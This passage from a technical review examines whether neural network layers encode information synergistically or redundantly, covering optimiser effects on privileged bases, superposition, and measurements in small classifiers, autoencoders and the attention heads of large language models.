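| Two neurons, 15° | 1.86 | 1.91 | 3.33 | 1.42 | 1.47 |
| Two neurons, 45° | 0.49 | 0.99 | 3.33 | 2.34 | 2.84 |
| 768 neurons, even spread | 0.001 | 0.71 | 3.33 | 2.61 | 3.33 |
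| Two neurons, 45°, weak second feature | 2.55 | 5.10 | 3.33 | −1.77 | 0.78 |
| 768 neurons, yes-or-no features at 5% | 0.0008 | 0.60 | 0.29 | −0.31 | 0.29 |

In the last row, no neuron is useful alone, yet the layer is redundant on balance. With the noise used here, a yes-or-no feature spread evenly across neurons gives net synergy only if it is present in about 18% to 82% of inputs. Many features that researchers look for in language models are much rarer than 18%. For these, the rotation argument supports the claim that single neurons carry little information, but not the claim that synergy outweighs redundancy.

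### What it assumes about training

Even when every rotation has the same loss, training can favour some rotations over others, depending on the starting weights and the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Researchers usually draw the starting weights independently from the same distribution, which has no preferred direction if it is Gaussian. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studies models that use two weight matrices only through their product. In these models, rotating both matrices rotates the gradient in the same way. Plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradient, so every step rotates too, and a run that starts from rotated weights ends at the rotated solution. With a Gaussian start, all rotations are therefore equally likely.

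Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, breaks rotational symmetry because it divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical gradient size. Computing this estimate involves squaring the coordinates one at a time, and squaring then rotating gives a different answer from rotating then squaring. Singh trained copies of a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) that computed the same function but started from different rotations inside the attention heads. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end the products of their query and key weights were 56% apart. RMSProp and Lion break the symmetry too. These results show that Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes, but not that Adam aligns features with those axes.

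Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested whether a language model with 200 million parameters had settled on an arbitrary rotation. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, through weight matrices that could absorb a rotation. They confirmed this by rotating a whole trained model, which barely changed its loss. If the model's rotation were arbitrary, the numbers in the stream for any one word should have looked like draws from a bell curve. Instead, far too many were extreme, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. Applying a random rotation made the distribution look like a bell curve.

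They then trained models with a fixed random rotation inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. These models learned just as well. The extreme values disappeared from the stream and reappeared in the basis in which the layers compute, so storage in the stream did not cause them. The researchers suspect Adam but don't consider the question settled. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, describes a way to separate the two explanations. If the parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterward, stochastic gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one.

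So the premise that every rotation is equally likely is false for most current language models, though having a few dozen unusual coordinates is far from every neuron having its own feature. The architecture can also break the symmetry slightly. *ARO* (2026) derives an exact rotational symmetry for residual streams with RMSNorm, which divides the stream by its overall size. But *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* notes that the usual version also has a learned gain, which doesn't commute with rotations.

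### Codes close to capacity

A separate argument is that a layer needs more synergy as it approaches its capacity. Ehrlich's example, 16 labels stored in four on-off neurons, is synergistic under the shared-exclusions measure, but its whole-minus-sum synergy is zero because each neuron carries 1 of the 4 bits.

The same reasoning also applies to layers that aren't full. If the target determines every neuron's activation, the information a neuron carries about the target equals the neuron's entropy. The entropies of the individual neurons add up to at least their joint entropy, so whole-minus-sum synergy can't be positive, and the layer is either redundant or neutral on balance. This holds for any network with rounded activations and no noise when the target is the entire input. Filling a layer removes the redundancy. Gutknecht and colleagues similarly conclude from their measurements that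 information becomes more vulnerable to the loss of single neurons as a layer gets closer to capacity.

The capacity argument works better for narrower questions, such as whether a label has a yes-or-no property that is true of 8 of the 16 labels. There are 12,870 such properties, and only 8 of them match a neuron or its opposite. If we pick a property at random, each neuron gives 0.05 bits about it on average. The four neurons' averages add up to 0.20 bits, while the whole layer gives 1 bit. In a dense code, the information about most possible properties is therefore synergistic, but a network could still use its four neurons for the four properties that people care about.

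In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) argue that an efficient code reuses each neuron for many concepts. They show that for some tasks the optimal code almost always cannot be decoded in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. Their argument applies only if the network is close to an optimal code. An image autoencoder they trained was only partway to an optimal code, with some redundancy, particularly in its early and late layers.

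### More features than neurons

A network may also have more features to represent than neurons. In an experiment by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, a small network compresses 20 features into 5 neurons and then reconstructs them. When every feature is always present, the network keeps the five most important ones and drops the rest. When features are usually absent, it stores extra ones along overlapping directions. This is called superposition.

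This assumes that the features are sparse, so that they rarely interfere, and that something nonlinear cleans up the interference. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* illustrates both assumptions with two yes-or-no features in a single neuron, one pushing it up by 1 and the other down by 1. A decoder with a ReLU makes an error only when both features are present, and it does better than dropping one feature if each is present less than half the time. A linear decoder never recovers more than half of either feature's variance. A shortage of neurons also doesn't always lead to sharing. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses the best share of a dimension to give each feature, and explains why some features get a whole dimension while others get nothing.

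Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, doesn't always make the layer synergistic overall. In one code reported in *Toy Models of Superposition*, with ten features, five neurons and very sparse inputs, each feature corresponds to a different pair of neurons. Suppose for simplicity that exactly one feature, chosen uniformly at random, is present at a time and turns on its two neurons. Whether a given feature is present then has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Each neuron in its pair gives 0.14 bits alone, and the pair together gives all 0.47, so the pair has a net synergy of 0.18 bits. However, the other three neurons also give 0.08 bits each, because any of them being on rules the feature out. The contributions of all five neurons add up to 0.53 bits, slightly more than the total, so the layer as a whole has net redundancy about the feature.

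Trained networks can compute with codes like this as well as store them. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on logical formulas and read the codes from the signs of the weights. To compute "A and B", a network sends both inputs to the same small set of neurons, which each do the same calculation, roughly ReLU(A + B − 1). This repetition makes the set redundant. The set is also synergistic, because each neuron belongs to other sets too, so one active neuron could mean any of several things and it takes several active neurons to tell which.

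### Targets that depend on combinations

Some targets are synergistic in the input itself. If the label is the exclusive-or of two pixels, neither pixel alone gives any information about it, and an early layer that only passes the pixels on has the same synergy. A later layer has to remove enough of that synergy for the output to be correct, but how much remains in the layers between depends on the solution the network learns.

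Here are two networks that compute the exclusive-or of A and B, each with two ReLU neurons:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network I | ReLU(A − B) | ReLU(B − A) | neuron 1 + neuron 2 |
| Network II | ReLU(A + B) | ReLU(A + B − 1) | neuron 1 − 2 · neuron 2 |

Network I behaves like the synergistic pair of nerve cells in Schneidman and colleagues' example. Each neuron gives 0.31 bits and the pair gives 1 bit, so the net synergy is 0.38 bits. In network II, neuron 1 gives the whole answer by itself because it counts how many inputs are on, and the net synergy is −0.31 bits. Both networks have the same task and loss.

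The argument from combinations therefore assumes that the layer has not yet computed the target. It is a strong argument for early layers and for questions that the network was never trained to answer. It also applies to layers that serve many tasks at once, because a layer can align its neurons with only a limited number of targets. Researchers have tested this case with multi-task training.

### Pressures in the other direction

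Several common features of networks and training make the neuron axes special, and the most important is the activation function. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it doesn't commute with rotation. For example, if two neurons have values 1 and −1, ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the values by 45 degrees, they become 1.41 and 0, ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. The next layer could undo a rotation of the ReLU's output, but the weights before the ReLU can't in general produce such a rotation.

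Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue the changes that preserve the function of a network with one nonlinear hidden layer. These all come down to adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons, and free rotation isn't among them. They can still change a synergy measurement. If we duplicate both neurons in network I and halve the output weights, the network computes the same function, but the information summed over single neurons doubles to 1.25 bits, which turns a net synergy of 0.38 bits into a net redundancy of 0.25 bits.

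*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests the influence of the activation function directly by using new functions that single out different axes. The activations clustered around those axes instead of the neurons' axes. But singling out an axis doesn't guarantee that a feature will lie on it, as the example of ten features on five ReLU neurons shows.

Costs on activity also favour alignment. If a feature of size 1 sits on one neuron, the total absolute activation is 1. If it is spread evenly over 768 neurons, the total is √768, or about 28. A penalty on absolute activations, which is a standard way to make activations sparse, therefore makes spreading expensive. (Sparse activations are a different matter from the sparse features that make superposition possible.)

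A penalty on squared activations is the same for every rotation of a representation, but this changes once activations can't be negative. Suppose two independent features are each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. If each of two neurons carries one feature, each needs a constant of 1 added to stay nonnegative, and their squared activations sum to 2.67 on average. After a 45-degree rotation, each neuron carries a mixture that can reach −1.41, so the constants have to be larger and the sum rises to 4.67. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) uses this combination of constraints to explain why single neurons become selective for single factors, and *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) applies it to specialised cells in the brain.

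Whether mixed neurons use less energy depends on which feature values occur together. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact condition under which linear autoencoders with nonnegative, energy-efficient neurons represent features in separate neurons. The condition concerns how widely the features' joint values are spread and doesn't require statistical independence. In the example above, suppose the two features are never large together, so that their absolute values add up to at most 1, and all allowed combinations are equally likely. The aligned layer then uses 2.33 units of energy, while the mixed one uses only 1.33.

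Dropout, which switches off a random fraction of neurons at each training step, penalises information that needs particular neurons to be present. Ver Steeg and colleagues speculated that it reduces synergy for this reason. Marshall and Kirchner calculate that if each layer drops a fraction *D* of its neurons, a code with no redundancy keeps (1 − D)ᴺ of the capacity after *N* layers, while an error-correcting code can keep 1 − D throughout. With 20% dropout and five layers, the first keeps 33% and the second can keep 80%.

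But a code can survive dropout without being readable from any single neuron. Suppose four neurons must carry one bit, and dropout removes each with probability ½. If all four copy the bit, it survives 94% of the time. If the bit is instead encoded as the exclusive-or of two other bits, each copied by two neurons, it survives 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a single dedicated neuron. Dropout favours the four copies when there are enough neurons for them. Otherwise, it may favour codes that spread information widely, and Marshall and Kirchner expect it to discourage neurons with a single meaning. The experiments are also hard to interpret. For example, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found less superposition with dropout.

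Extra neurons reduce synergy because they leave room for copies and for dedicated neurons. In the earlier example of 16 labels and a random property that is true of half of them, the separate contributions of four binary neurons add up to 0.20 bits on average. With a one-hot code on 16 neurons, they add up to 1.05 bits, so there is no net synergy, although each neuron gives only 0.07 bits.

A classifier's output layer normally uses a one-hot code for the labels, so each of its neurons stands for one label. Neurons in the last hidden layer needn't have individual meanings, since the output weights can compensate for any rotation of that layer. Some training methods do give hidden layers preferred directions. Matryoshka learning trains the first few coordinates of a representation to do the task alone, then does the same for progressively longer prefixes. A rotation that mixes an early coordinate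 with a late one changes the loss, and *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) finds that the resulting axes line up with the training objective. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, instead add biases to the queries and values in attention. These biases are sampled for each training batch rather than learned, and they give a preferred direction to a space that otherwise has none.

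### When "most" would follow

By the rotation argument, most representations would be synergistic on balance if the layer had no special axes, the optimiser treated all rotations alike, the features were about equally strong, and the layer held more than about 0.7 bits about each feature. Residual streams nearly meet the first condition, but Adam violates the second and rare features violate the last. The last condition is unnecessary if synergy is measured as union synergy, which makes the claim much easier to defend. For neurons just after a ReLU, the first condition fails, so any synergy has to come from crowding, the task, or features that happen to share neurons.

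Whether "most" is true also depends on which targets we count. If each of the 768 features has its own neuron and the target is a random weighted mixture of all the features, a typical neuron gives about 0.001 bits about the mixture, the sum over neurons is about 0.71 bits, and the layer gives 3.33 bits, exactly as in the evenly rotated layer. Any layer, even one in which every neuron has a clear meaning, is synergistic about almost every direction in its activation space. The claim is therefore informative about training only if the targets are chosen for some other reason, such as being features the network uses or concepts people want to find.

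## What has been measured in image classifiers, autoencoders and other small networks

Researchers have mostly used class labels to test whether learned representations are synergistic. A label is a fair choice because a classifier's loss depends on it, so any synergy about it can't result from choosing an arbitrary mixture of features as the target. The networks in these tests are tiny by current standards, partly because a full decomposition becomes impractical at about five neurons.

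### Class labels during training

In one of the earliest studies, *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models* (2017), Tax, Mediano and Shanahan followed pairs of hidden neurons in restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of generative network that models the probability of its inputs through a layer of hidden units. In a short first phase of training, the neurons learned the same (redundant) information about the target. They then specialised, and each neuron gained unique information. In smaller networks, single neurons also became more specific to certain features.

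Analyzing neurons in pairs misses information that takes three or more neurons to obtain, so Ehrlich later decomposed the label information in whole layers of five neurons. The main network classified handwritten digits from MNIST and had seven fully connected layers, from 784 input pixels to ten output neurons, one per digit. Three successive layers had five neurons each, with eight activation levels per neuron. Ehrlich trained 20 copies from different starting weights for 100,000 passes through the data. Representational complexity, the average number of neurons needed to obtain a piece of label information, fell during training in all three layers and was lower in later layers.

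How much synergy a given complexity allows follows from the definition. Every piece of information takes at least one neuron to obtain, and a synergistic piece takes at least two. If a share *s* of the information is synergistic and no atom is negative, the average can't be lower than 1 + s, so

s ≤ C − 1

At most 10% of the label information in a layer with a complexity of 1.1 comes from combinations of neurons. This limit is only a guide for Ehrlich's results, because the shared-exclusions measure can produce negative atoms.

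These layers also had a capacity of 15 bits, far more than the label's 3.32 bits of entropy. The argument that crowded layers need synergy therefore predicts little synergy about the label here, even though the layers had only five neurons.

With one output neuron per digit, the output layer has a complexity of 1. To test whether the hidden layers simply took on this layer's structure, Ehrlich trained 20 networks with four output neurons that represent the digit in binary, a code with a complexity of 1.46. The hidden layers' complexity rose briefly after about ten training passes and then fell below 1.46, so their code ended up simpler than the output code.

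Ehrlich also trained ten copies of a larger network on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It had three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by fully connected layers of 128, 32, 5 and 5 neurons. Complexity in the two five-neuron layers stayed roughly level for about ten passes through the training data, apart from a small rise, and then fell to nearly 1. It was again lower in the later layer. The network classified 99.9% of its training images correctly but only 68.9% of new ones. Ehrlich measured complexity on the training images, so the result may partly describe how the network stored images it had memorised.

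Ehrlich also studied a wider layer, the ten-neuron layer of a digit network with four activation levels. The complexity calculated from random pairs of neurons fell during training, much as it did in the five-neuron layers. The true complexity is between one and two times this value. Complexity also fell when Ehrlich decomposed five randomly chosen neurons instead of the whole layer, though the results varied widely across the 26 sets tried for each network.

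### New images and random labels

Complexity was consistently higher on test images than on training images from about the hundredth pass onwards. Ehrlich added 50,000 extra digits to the usual 10,000 test images, so both sets contained 60,000 images and a difference in sample size can't explain the gap. The test images may still have produced a greater variety of activation patterns, which would increase the bias from counting. Either way, the evidence against synergy is somewhat weaker for images the network hasn't seen.

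The gap was widest in the five networks that Ehrlich trained on shuffled labels. They correctly predicted 30% of the training labels and 10.2% of the test labels, which is about chance.

Ehrlich suggests that this gap could help researchers study overfitting, but there is a simpler explanation. The test labels were random too, so the layers had no real information about them. Any information that counting found must have come from chance matches between activation patterns and labels. Such matches look highly synergistic, so we would expect noise to produce a high complexity on these test images.

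### A second look at the digit classifier

Gutknecht and colleagues repeated the digit experiment in 2025 with measures that don't depend on how redundancy is defined. This wasn't an independent replication, because Ehrlich is a co-author and the network has nearly the same design. They trained ten copies of the network for 10,000 passes through the training images and reached 99.9% accuracy on those images and 95.5% on new ones.

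The degree of redundancy, the average number of single neurons that provide a piece of label information, rose sharply during the first pass in all three five-neuron layers. After that, it rose only slightly in the two earlier layers but kept rising in the last one. The degree of vulnerability, the average number of neurons whose individual removal would lose a piece of information, fell during training and was lower in later layers. The two measures don't have to move in opposite directions mathematically, so their agreement adds some evidence.

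The trained network gets almost every training label right, so every layer must carry nearly all of the 3.32 bits of label information. The degree of redundancy can therefore differ between trained layers only because their single neurons differ in how much label information they carry. In a layer of five neurons, the average neuron by itself carries about 0.66 bits times the degree of redundancy, or about 1.3 bits if the degree is 2.

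A rising degree of redundancy does not prove that redundancy dominates. Gutknecht and colleagues show that, for n neurons and if no atom is negative, more than half of the information is certain to be redundant only when the degree exceeds (n + 1)/2. This threshold is 3 for five neurons and 64.5 for 128.

They suggest that the trend arises because each layer can only lose information about the input, which leaves later layers more room for copies of what remains. They also conjecture that redundant codes are more robust to small changes in the input and so generalise better. Their experiments don't test either idea.

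### When other measures disagree

The two results on depth look less secure under other measures. Ehrlich also calculated Reing and colleagues' average order of information for the same networks. It fell only in the early passes, didn't fall steadily, and stayed higher than the representational complexity. It also showed no consistent difference between earlier and later layers.

Much of this disagreement is predictable, because Reing's measure describes randomly chosen groups of neurons instead of the best group. If each piece of label information is available from any one of *r* neurons in a layer of *n*, and from nowhere else, its representational complexity is 1 but its average order is

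(n + 1)/(r + 1)

In a layer of five neurons, the average order is 3 if only one neuron has the information, 2 if two have it, and 1 only if all five do. A layer with no synergy can therefore have an average order well above 1. Ehrlich found that, by the end of training, the decomposition assigned much more of the information to single neurons than Reing's measure did, as expected if a few neurons in each layer held each piece.

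The lack of a difference between layers is harder to explain. The share of information that Reing's measure assigns to single neurons is exactly the degree of redundancy divided by the number of neurons, and Gutknecht and colleagues found that redundancy rises with depth. They studied different networks, and the higher orders can offset a change in the lowest one, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. Still, the rise in redundancy makes the result on depth less certain than the result on training.

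Ehrlich also compared complexity with the local intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many numbers it takes to describe the activation patterns around a given point. The dimension rose and then fell during training, and it showed no consistent order across layers either. The estimate doesn't take the label into account, so it could reflect differences between images of the same digit.

The clearest contrary result comes from Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*. They trained 20 digit classifiers, each with three hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons and at least 96% accuracy. They calculated the O-information of groups of neurons together with the label, using the neurons' values before the ReLU. In each layer they tested all 38,760 possible groups of six neurons, then built larger groups by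 adding one neuron at a time to the best group so far. They recorded the most redundant and the most synergistic group of each size in each layer.

Redundancy dominated in the first layer and synergy in the last. This is the opposite of the trend with depth in the five-neuron layers. Clauw and colleagues think the first layer contains general features that many classes share, such as edges, and the last layer contains class-specific features. They note that their result seems to contradict earlier work on single-neuron importance by Liu, Amjad and Geiger, who found redundancy in the last layers.

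This result does not show that single neurons in the last layer are uninformative about the label, mainly because O-information can be negative even when every neuron is useful by itself. For example, suppose two independent neurons each have a variance of 1, and the target is their sum plus noise with a variance of 0.5. Each neuron gives 0.37 bits about the target, and the pair gives 1.16 bits, so the O-information is 0.74 − 1.16 = −0.42. The neurons contribute separate evidence about the target, as one would expect just before a classifier's output.

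The search also finds a layer's most extreme groups, not its typical ones. The estimator maps each variable's values onto a bell curve by rank. If the label was converted the same way, as the description suggests, the analysis treated the digits 0 to 9 as an ordered scale. A neuron that responds equally to 0 and 9 but to nothing in between would then look almost unrelated to the label.

Clauw and colleagues tested whether the synergistic groups mattered by retraining them. They drew on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a network contains a smaller network that can match its performance when trained alone. They kept the most synergistic group in each layer, froze the other neurons, and trained again from the starting weights. Accuracy dropped less than when they chose neurons at random or ranked them by how much information each had about the label. Both versions of that ranking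 did about as well as random choice.

This supports choosing neurons as a group, but it doesn't show that the neurons worked synergistically. Ranking neurons individually can select several that carry the same information, while a group with low O-information contains few such duplicates, so avoiding duplicates could produce the same advantage.

### A face autoencoder with a narrow middle

Labels carry little information, so even small layers have more capacity than they need. Gutknecht and colleagues tested a more demanding target, the input image itself, using an autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs photographs of faces. The autoencoder had three convolutional layers, a fully connected bottleneck, and three layers that rebuilt the image. The researchers trained ten networks for each of four bottleneck sizes (12, 16, 20 and 128 neurons). The average squared error on the training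 images was about 0.009 with 128 neurons and 0.021 with 12.

With 128 neurons, the degree of vulnerability was zero in every layer, up to numerical error. In every layer except the first, the degree of redundancy rose quickly during the first pass, and the layers that rebuilt the image were more redundant than the compressing layers of the same size. The narrow bottlenecks had less redundancy and more vulnerability, and both effects were strongest in the narrowest one. Gutknecht and colleagues therefore link vulnerability to a lack of spare capacity.

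Some of this pattern would probably appear without any learning. If every image produces its own activation pattern, the joint information about the input equals the logarithm of the number of images, however many neurons the layer has. With 100,000 images, that is 16.6 bits. If each neuron carries 2 bits, the degree of redundancy is

| Bottleneck neurons | Sum over single neurons (bits) | Joint information (bits) | Degree of redundancy |
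|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 40 | 16.6 | 2.4 |
| 128 | 256 | 16.6 | 15.4 |

The vulnerability of zero is also uninformative in a layer this wide, because any 127 of its neurons have more than enough capacity to distinguish all the images. An untrained network would be the obvious comparison.

The narrow bottlenecks also did not end up very vulnerable. Their degree of vulnerability jumped to about 1 early in the first pass, when some networks had less than one bit of information about the input and a single neuron could hold all of it. It then settled at much lower values. If no atom is negative, at least a fraction 1 − v̄ of the information survives the loss of any one neuron, so some would survive even with only 12 neurons.

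The autoencoder experiment shows that narrow layers shift toward synergy. It also has a limit, because synergy cannot outweigh redundancy in any layer when the target is the whole input and the activations are a fixed function of it.

### Several inputs and several tasks

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2024; first version 2022), Proca, Rosas and colleagues examined whether networks need synergy to combine information. They trained ten small networks per setting, most with one or two layers of ten neurons, on tasks that require different amounts of combination. They measured the synergy between pairs of neurons about the joint activity of the next layer and reported it as a share of the pair's information, averaged over pairs. They used the minimum-mutual-information measure and checked the results with Williams and Beer's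 original measure.

The simplest tasks were logic gates with two binary inputs. A copy gate outputs the first input and ignores the second, while an exclusive-or gate's output depends on both. Proca and colleagues trained networks on each gate with four levels of dropout, switching off between none and half of the neurons at each step. Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both gates. It also reduced the redundancy and synergy between the inputs and the first layer for the copy gate, apparently because the network learned to discard the irrelevant input. For the exclusive-or gate, these quantities stayed the same.

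The result supports Ver Steeg and colleagues' guess that dropout encourages a network to store information in more than one place. But the test involved very little information. A gate with two binary inputs has four possible inputs, so the ten neurons had at most 2 bits to represent.

Proca and colleagues then removed neurons from the trained networks, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Removing the most synergistic neurons did more damage, especially for exclusive-or. Exclusive-or networks remained sensitive to this removal even after training with dropout. Copy networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of the neurons had been removed.

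In the next test, agents were trained by trial and error in Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional environment. An agent stood on a platform between barriers of two types, and a reward lay either in front of it or behind it, depending on the exclusive-or of the barrier types on its left and right. Some agents then moved on to a version with a third barrier, where the reward's direction depended on all three. Their synergy rose significantly, although they never learned the new rule perfectly. Other agents moved on to longer platforms, which delayed the reward but left the rule unchanged. They learned every version, and their synergy didn't rise significantly.

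In the last experiments, Proca and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs, on decision tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments. In each task the network had to identify the stronger of two signals. The signals arrived through one of two input channels, and in some tasks the network had to ignore signals in the other. The networks learned pairs of tasks, either one after the other or mixed together.

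When both tasks used the same channel, the order of training made little difference to accuracy or synergy. When the tasks used different channels, networks trained on them one after the other partly forgot the first task and had lower synergy than networks trained on both together, which solved both. Synergy therefore grew when a new task required the network to use an additional source of information, not simply with the number of tasks.

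Proca and colleagues interpret synergy as a sign that neurons take part in several tasks, and unique information as a sign that they specialise. Their measure can't separate these two cases, because it also assigns synergy to two neurons that simply carry different information.

Suppose each neuron in a ten-neuron layer carries exactly one bit and passes it to the next layer. If all ten carry the same bit, the average synergy over pairs is zero. If five carry a bit for one task and the other five carry a bit for another, 25 of the 45 pairs contain different bits. The measure counts half of the information in each of those pairs as synergy, so the average rises to 28%. The increase comes from specialisation, since no neuron combines anything. Williams and Beer's measure has the same defect, so agreement between the two measures doesn't rule out specialisation as the cause. A positive whole-minus-sum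 synergy would, because that measure is never positive in this example.

The lesion results have the same weakness. A neuron that scores highly on this measure adds information to most of its partners, so it has few duplicates. Removing it should hurt performance whether or not it is synergistic in the stricter sense. Proca and colleagues leave open whether the synergistic neurons matter because they combine sources, because they carry more information together, or because losing one disrupts the rest.

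Their findings on depth are preliminary because they did not control for layer size. Synergy was highest between the inputs and the first layer in both the logic-gate networks and the Animal-AI agents. This is more consistent with the falling complexity in the digit classifiers than with Clauw and colleagues' finding of a synergistic last layer, though the target is different.

### Synergy before a network generalises

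In some networks, accuracy on new examples stays poor long after the network has memorised its training examples, and then rises suddenly. Researchers call this "grokking". Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo studied it in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024), using networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. They trained five networks in each setting, each with a single hidden layer of 250 ReLU neurons, on 40% of the 9,409 possible sums.

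Clauw and colleagues sorted the neurons into ten groups with similar activity, reduced each group to one variable, and calculated the O-information of every combination of groups. They recorded the most synergistic and the most redundant combination throughout training. With weak weight decay, they describe this sequence:

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | low | high | Neurons learn simple, similar patterns |
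| Emergence | rises | falls | The network starts to combine features |
| Divergence | falls | falls | The attempt fails and the network overfits |
| Delayed emergence | rises | rises | The network finds a combination that generalises |
| Decoupling | falls | rises | The network drops interactions it doesn't need |

With stronger weight decay, synergy peaked higher, and the networks went straight from that peak to decoupling and generalised after a shorter delay. Networks that started from larger weights and trained without weight decay also made a direct transition, and their redundancy dropped before synergy rose.

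Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak in synergy predicts whether a network will generalise. Their networks with a weight decay of 0.1 or 2 had this peak and generalised, while those with 10 or 50 had lower synergy and didn't. They tested few settings, and they say that the prediction needs more models and statistical tests. In Ehrlich's networks with shuffled labels, complexity also peaked as the networks began to fit the training labels, although there was nothing for them to generalise. The two studies use different measures, but a peak in synergy may also accompany memorisation.

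To test whether the synergistic groups caused the improvement, Clauw and colleagues trained them alone, with every other neuron set to zero. With a weight decay of 2, the synergistic part generalised in fewer passes than the full network. But in the networks that went straight to the emergence phase, the remaining neurons did nearly as well when trained alone, so this is only weak evidence that the synergistic part was special.

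The O-information in this study also differs from the quantities in the other classifier results because it doesn't include the correct answer. It describes how the groups of neurons depend on one another, not what they reveal about the sum. Grouping similar neurons also removes much of the redundancy before the calculation. Because Clauw and colleagues rescaled synergy and redundancy separately to between 0 and 1, the curves show when each rises or falls but not which is larger.

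### Are most representations in small networks synergistic?

The table lists the experiments. A dash means that the entry doesn't apply or that the findings above don't include the number.

| Study | Network and units | Target | Measure | Runs | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax and colleagues, 2017 | Restricted Boltzmann machines, pairs of neurons | Target variable | Partial information decomposition | – | Redundant information first, then unique information |
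| Ehrlich | Digit classifier, layers of 5 | Label | Representational complexity | 20 | Falls with training and depth |
| Ehrlich | Photograph classifier, layers of 5 | Label | Representational complexity | 10 | Falls to nearly 1 |
| Gutknecht and colleagues, 2025 | Digit classifier, layers of 5 | Label | Degrees of redundancy and vulnerability | 10 | Redundancy rises and vulnerability falls with depth |
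| Clauw and colleagues, 2022 | Digit classifier, layers of 20 | Label, as one variable among the neurons | O-information | 20 | Redundant first layer, synergistic last layer |
| Gutknecht and colleagues, 2025 | Face autoencoder, bottleneck of 12 to 128 | Input image | Degrees of redundancy and vulnerability | 10 per size | Narrower layers are less redundant and more vulnerable |
| Proca and colleagues, 2024 | Logic gates, agents and recurrent networks, pairs of neurons | Next layer | Minimum mutual information | 10 per setting | More synergy when the network must use more sources |
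| Clauw and colleagues, 2024 | Modular addition, 250 neurons in 10 groups | – | O-information | 5 per setting | Synergy peaks, then falls as the network generalises |

In small classifiers, the evidence is mostly against learned representations being synergistic about class labels. In experiments by Ehrlich and by Gutknecht and colleagues, training made single neurons more informative about the label. On CIFAR10, the complexity after training was so close to 1 that little of the label information can have required several neurons. This conclusion relies heavily on work by one research group and on layers with far more capacity than the label requires. The main exception is the synergistic last layer reported by Clauw and colleagues, though its neurons could still each be informative on their own.

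The claim has more support when the layer is narrow relative to the information it must carry, when the network has to use several sources of information, or when the target is something other than the label. Even then, the support is limited, because the autoencoder experiment could not have found net synergy, and Proca and colleagues used the measure that gives the highest synergy of any nonnegative decomposition. No one has shown that synergy outweighs redundancy in any of these small networks for most reasonable choices of target.

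## What has been measured in large language models

A single layer of a large language model can have thousands of neurons, far too many for a full decomposition, so researchers looking for synergy measure larger components, usually two at a time. The most detailed results are in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the middle layers of several models process information synergistically, while the early and late layers rely on redundancy.

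### From a head's output to a synergy rank

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, every attention head combines information from the earlier tokens, weighted by relevance, into a list of numbers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded only the L2 norm of that list, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. They gave each model 60 prompts in six categories, from correcting "He go to school every day" to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another. The model wrote 100 tokens in reply to each prompt, which gave a series of 100 norms for each head. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they measured experts instead of heads. Experts are parallel sub-networks within a layer, and the model uses only a few of them for each token.

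They then took the heads in pairs and calculated how much the current norms of heads X and Y reveal about the norms of both heads at the next token:

I(X now, Y now; X next, Y next)

An extension of PID called integrated information decomposition splits this quantity into sixteen atoms. At each of the two moments, the pair can hold information in four ways: redundantly, uniquely in X, uniquely in Y, or synergistically. Each atom combines one way of holding it now with one way of holding it at the next token. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used two of these atoms. Their "synergy" is information that is synergistic at both moments, and their "redundancy" is information that is redundant at both.

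They averaged each pair's values over tokens and prompts, and then over all the pairs that include a given head. They then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. A head with a high synergy-redundancy rank ranks higher among the heads in its model for synergy than for redundancy.

### The pattern across layers

In models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek families, the average rank is low in the early layers, high in the middle and low again in the late layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a "synergistic core". They also studied copies of Pythia-1B that its developers had saved at many points in training. The pattern is absent from the earliest copies and forms gradually during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

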